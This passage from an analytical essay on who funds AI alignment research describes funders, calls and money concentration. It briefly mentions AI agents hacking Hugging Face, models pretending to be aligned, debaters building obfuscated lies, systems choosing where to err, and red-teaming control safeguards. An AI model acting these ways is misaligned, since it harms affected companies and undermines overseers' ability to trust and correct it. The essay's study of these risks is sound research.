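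Payroll records like those Babina and colleagues used cover every employee on a research grant, so they could also identify students whom a paper's acknowledgments may not mention. Babina and colleagues begin their article with a suitable test case, the fall in DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004. An investigator could compare the later papers of researchers who depended on that money with those of colleagues who did not. A similar study of GARD would show whether its teams kept working on adversarial examples after the program's funding stopped.

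## Who funds alignment research now and what they ask for

The Future of Life Institute awarded about $6.5 million in 2015 and had more good proposals than it could pay for. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $352 million to AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. These sums also cover computer security and programmes that bring people into the field, so only part of the money goes to alignment research.

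Money is no longer the main constraint, at least for groups that Coefficient trusts. The official who leads this work writes that a shortage of grantmaking staff limits it most, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient still expects to turn down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

### Funders and their calls

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do "rigorous alignment research". Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is known for work on AI control. This means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against the people who run it.

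The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a joint fund with other governments, companies and philanthropies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In that February 2026 announcement, the government promised a second round, but AISI now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026.

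Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has invested most heavily in proofs. The goal of its Safeguarded AI programme is to pair a capable AI system with a mathematical model of its surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a program that checks the system's plans against both. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a tally of grants up to mid-2026, puts the programme at $74 million.

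Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered grants that could reach $5 million or more per project in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. A much larger newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, forecasts that the foundation will spend about $250 million in 2026 on "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as model safety. Smaller AI companies have also started to offer grants. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers credits for its own model-training service in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

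| Funder or call | Money and date | Subjects named | How it judges or limits the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all AI safety grants | $351M in 2025; over $1B expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security, support for the field | Staff investigate each proposal; a typical grant needs one more person's approval |
| Open Philanthropy's technical call | About $40M; closed April 2025 | Deception, unintended goals, monitoring, transparency | Staff judgment; a high bar for three topics |
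| Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | Over £27M; first awards February 2026 | Preventing harmful actions by misaligned systems | Five criteria, then milestones; only alignment and control |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | About $74M | Proofs that a system's plans meet a specification | Depends on a model of the world and a written specification |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | Up to $5M or more per project; closed May 2026 | Understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced systems | Technical projects of one to three years |
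| OpenAI Foundation | About $250M expected in 2026 | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, effects on young people | No open call in the summer of 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits per project; closed September 2026 | Safer open models, alignment failures, forecasts of risk | Relevance to important safety problems; models whose weights are public |

Most of the calls in the table explicitly mention misaligned behaviour, and none is for research on local robustness. Five years earlier, Open Philanthropy was funding research on robustness to small changes in images. The US government's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme and DARPA's newer calls also moved away from local robustness.

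### The Alignment Project's call for proofs

Applicants to the Alignment Project had to address at least one of two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these questions into problems for particular disciplines, so that a mathematician or a psychologist can start with familiar terms.

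Proofs come up mainly under complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* argues that high confidence in alignment will require formal guarantees as well as observations. Many plans for training safe AI rely on people, or weaker AI systems, to supervise stronger ones. The institute wants to know when such supervision provably works.

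In debate, one of these plans, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. If an honest debater could always expose a lie, training both systems to win should make them honest. But a dishonest debater can construct an "obfuscated argument", a long chain of reasoning with a mistake that neither the judge nor the opponent can find in a reasonable time. UK AISI's alignment team accepts in its research agenda that honesty can be far harder than deception in some versions of debate.

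Solving that problem would usually guarantee that the system is right with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is 0.001 and the system answers a million questions, it may get 1,000 wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the questions are about whether a new AI model is safe to release. If the errors fall at random, about one will be on a release question. But a system that could choose its errors could get every release question wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time. AISI wants theory that covers this case, because ordinary learning theory assumes that failures are random.

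This property concerns honesty and is much more ambitious than local robustness. It still leaves out part of the problem, since an honest system could have goals its developers never intended.

Funders could also influence research after publishing a call for proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a selection process that began with statements of up to 500 words. Each shortlisted team worked for four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped refine the proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed it. A sponsor could change a project's topic far more directly than the wording of a call could, and the change would not appear in a grant database or an acknowledgment.

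AISI judged the short statements on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. It wanted proposals that went "beyond incremental improvements", which would have counted against a plan to raise a benchmark score by a few points. It also wanted clearly defined outcomes, and it pays teams monthly in arrears once they have reported on their milestones. Experimental laboratories can plan around these terms more easily than mathematicians, who can't promise to prove a theorem by a set date. AISI agrees the reporting schedule with each team and may pay some in advance, so it could make the terms easier for mathematicians to meet.

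The project's practical help also favours experiments. Amazon Web Services provides more computing power than most universities can afford, and researchers can get credits for using commercial models. Theorists need little of this, although AISI also offers them an expert to discuss ideas with.

Researchers shaped this call, as they had earlier ones. AISI acknowledges that some areas of its agenda are more detailed because its staff or collaborators had worked on them. Irving and two colleagues had proposed debate in 2018, and he was AISI's chief scientist when it launched the fund.

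### Open Philanthropy's call on goals and deception

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) starts from the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them". It lists 21 research areas, with a star on those the funder most wanted and a dagger on those for which it set a high standard.

| Group | Areas | Starred | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Inputs that lead an AI agent to pursue something its developers tried to prevent |
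| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Models that pretend to be aligned during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Detecting harmful actions from a model's internal activity |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Entirely new ways to align superhuman systems |

Half of the eight starred areas are in adversarial machine learning, the field that grew out of research on adversarial examples. The concern is now an agent that competently does the wrong thing rather than a mislabelled image, but the method is familiar. A "blue team" tries to make a system follow a specification of safe behaviour, which someone still has to write, and a "red team" looks for cases in which the system doesn't follow it.

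Open Philanthropy did not star the question closest to goal and value properties, which is whether language models have stable values or goals at all. Two of the three high-bar areas, conceptual work on what the risks are and entirely new approaches to superhuman systems, are probably the areas where results are hardest to test. But Open Philanthropy warned that its list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, so the ranking may reflect their expertise more than a preference for measurable work.

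In one starred area, Open Philanthropy asked for ways to estimate the probability of rare, disastrous behaviour from a model's internal workings, because testing can't measure it well. If a model behaves disastrously in one conversation in a billion, a test of a million random conversations has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, but a company whose model has a billion conversations a day should expect this to happen about once a day. The approach resembles neural network verification, but it produces an estimated probability instead of a proof. It also requires a way to recognise the bad outcome.

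Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for only 300 words, and its grants ranged from about $50,000 to $5 million. The money could pay for a single project, a new professor's laboratory, an existing institute, a new organisation or access to commercial models. Open Philanthropy did not set a common score like those in GARD or restrict applicants to a particular test system. Proposals outside the 21 areas were eligible but had lower priority.

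Open Philanthropy called this round partly an experiment to measure demand for such funding. It said it had already seen many researchers switch to safety and do influential work. Funders have an incentive to say this, but if it is true, machine learning researchers change topics more readily than the biomedical scientists Myers studied.

### How concentrated the money is

Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses based on public information, but the differences between funders are so large that moderate errors would not change the overall pattern. The table omits two small funds for which the bulletin gives only one year's figure.

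| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M |

Coefficient's share of the total is expected to fall from 74% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, when the three largest funders together are expected to provide 90% of the money. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, is 0.57 for 2025 and 0.38 for 2026, equivalent to about 1.8 and 2.6 equal funders. The field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient, but its funding remains very concentrated.

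These figures cover AI safety in general and exclude government funding and companies' spending on their own research. Some money is counted twice, because one funder may give to another. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so its $350 million may reflect more independent opinions than a single foundation's budget would.

It is harder to find out how much goes to each subject. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $763.6 million in individual grants. Of this, $96.7 million went to evaluations of AI systems and $326.1 million to building up the field, a category that includes large government programmes. The list attributes only about $1 million to interpretability. That can't be close to the true figure, since a third of the research areas in one $40 million call for proposals were about transparency.

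*A genealogy of AI safety* also concludes that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. But it records only about $335 million in grants from all funders between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient committed in 2025 alone. It therefore misses too many philanthropic grants to support the conclusion. Coefficient itself funded another overview of the field, a 2025 survey of research agendas by Arb Research.

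### The Anthropic founders' pledge

A much larger source of money may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. One percent of the founders' pledge would be about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

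Pollard reports that the donors' priorities are still unclear, and charities that work on global health and animal welfare hope for some of the money. Neither the 80% figure nor the fund's name means that any of it will go to alignment research. Many employees, who may also become large donors, can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

According to Pollard, at least two of the founders hold senior posts at the company, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Jared Kaplan as chief science officer. A researcher living on a grant from either of them would depend on someone who helps run a leading AI company.

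Pledges based on a company's value can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange fortune, promised about $160 million when it started in 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety* could trace only $18.7 million in AI safety grants made before the exchange collapsed that November. Some recipients had to return money. Anthropic is a very different business, but an 80% fall in its share price would reduce the founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion.

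Existing funders might not be able to fill the gap. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Coefficient, and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, as did Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). If they kept their stakes, a fall in AI shares would hurt several of the largest funders at once. One reply in Chen's discussion is that research money might matter less if AI stalled.

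### Scores and the alternatives to them

Researchers who studied robustness had scores to improve, but those who studied goals did not. Alignment funders could create a similar imbalance among their applicants by rewarding whatever is easy to count. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers to turn alignment's conceptual problems into "concrete, measurable tasks", and a team could make progress on such a task without making progress on the original problem.

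The strongest argument for scores comes from the history of robustness research. Researchers repeatedly trusted defences that failed as soon as someone tested them properly, and without measurements they might have kept trusting them. Alignment researchers have even more reason for caution, because a model that has learned to deceive its testers could look like a success. Funders who refused to measure anything would have to rely on reputation and persuasive writing.

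A test with an active opponent avoids some of the difficulty. In the control evaluations that Open Philanthropy marked with a star, researchers try to get harmful actions past a set of safeguards. The safeguards still get a score, but handling a fixed list of examples isn't enough to get a good one. This works for questions about what a system can do, but is less useful for deciding what goals the system should have.

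Funders can also support people for long enough that they don't need quick results. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute supported individuals for renewable terms of several years and tolerated early failure. Its researchers published high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more new subjects. However, the institute had picked them for their promise, and even careful matching may not remove that advantage. Coefficient's multi-year grants and Open Philanthropy's support for new laboratories follow a similar approach, but neither has yet produced a similar comparison for alignment.

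### A few like-minded funders

When a few people with similar opinions control most of the money, an unusual idea has few chances of being funded. Suppose five funders each have a 20% chance of accepting an odd but valuable proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they always reach the same decision, it stays at 20%, however many funders there are.

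In this field, however, the like-minded funders were often the ones who paid for neglected questions. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems in the leading companies' safety research up to mid-2024. By then, Open Philanthropy had given about $25 million to Redwood, which studies that problem. Delaney and colleagues also expected research on models deliberately built to misbehave to progress slowly without outside money, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals marked experiments with hidden "backdoors" in models as a priority. A larger and more varied group of funders might have neglected both subjects, as the defence agencies and car makers mostly did.

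That record is good only for the questions these funders happened to notice. They later set a high bar for conceptual work, and a theorist whom Coefficient rejects has few other funders to turn to. One remedy is to let more people decide. Each partner in the Alignment Project may score proposals by its own criteria, and Manifund, a small platform, lets selected individuals make grants independently. Coefficient has moved more decisions to the specialists who investigate grants. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for the institute he founded to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Faster decisions with fewer approvals allow more variety in what gets funded, but also more mistakes.

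Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders. Its September 2026 call, *Project Tailwind*, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". New organisations could broaden the field if their founders bring their own ideas, though Coefficient will choose the founders.

### Money from AI companies

Companies have full access to the most capable models, which philanthropies can't buy. A university team that works only with small public models may study failures that don't occur in large ones. Companies can also provide computing power on a scale few universities can match.

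Safety findings may embarrass the company that paid for the research. A company can also steer outside research by choosing what access to give. Thinking Machines Lab's credits work only on its own service, and its grants are for work on models whose weights anyone can download. These limits are reasonable for a business that releases such models, but they narrow the questions researchers can study. Applying for the lab's *Safety Research Grants* took little work, since it asked for a one-page project summary, the contributors' CVs, and organisational and contact details.

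Companies can also change their minds about funding alignment research. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Putting a public body between a company and the researchers it funds gives some protection against the company's influence. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, but AISI runs the selection. Each partner can still use its own criteria, though, so a company could avoid paying for research it finds awkward. The NSF had a stricter arrangement for its programme with Open Philanthropy, whose staff could watch the reviews but not take part in the decisions.

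Independent donors offer another way around the problem. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days in 2026, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. Redwood's main funder was Coefficient, so it did not depend on OpenAI to survive. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) raises the objection that this independence will weaken if future donations come from the value of AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Donors could reduce this conflict of interest by selling their shares early and giving the cash to funds they don't control.

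### Proofs that AI systems write

Early robustness research was popular partly because it didn't require a detailed specification. Proving more complicated properties took too much expert labour. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs about ordinary software, which may reduce the labour needed.

Suppose an AI system proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input. Almost every program should avoid memory errors, so, as with local robustness, an engineer can ask for the proof without explaining what the program is for.

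Such proofs are about code, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. An AI system could in principle prove that the software running a language model does the arithmetic correctly. The proof would hold for any weights, so it would be just as valid for a deceptive model as for an honest one.

A proof about the network itself has to account for its weights. AI systems can help with such proofs too, since Vibecheck's developers used one to build their verification program. But the largest language models are thousands of times bigger than any network in the verification contest. Better programs may let researchers prove more about small networks long before anyone can prove much about language models.

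Besides size, another obstacle to proving claims about a model's goals is defining them. To prove that a model never deceives its users, someone would need a definition of deception that a computer could check. According to UK AISI's *Interpretability*, whether people can tell when an AI system is lying is still an open problem. An AI system could propose a definition, but people would have to decide whether it captured what they meant, and they could get it wrong. The aircraft engineers got one of their ten properties wrong even though they had a table of good advice to compare against.

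AI-written proofs may help sooner with theories such as debate, because proving a theorem about a method of supervision doesn't require analysing billions of weights. Researchers would then have to check whether real models satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Proofs about code could also strengthen AI control. For example, an engineer can specify that an agent's software must never send data to an address outside an approved list, and an AI system might prove that the surrounding program enforces the rule.

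The Alignment Project asks how to stop a system from doing harm and how to build one that doesn't try to. Making proofs easier to produce helps more with the first question than the second. Funders who pay for whatever researchers can now prove would mostly get secure software. To get more, they could pay people to write specifications and test them against human judgment, as the German car makers did for pedestrian detection.
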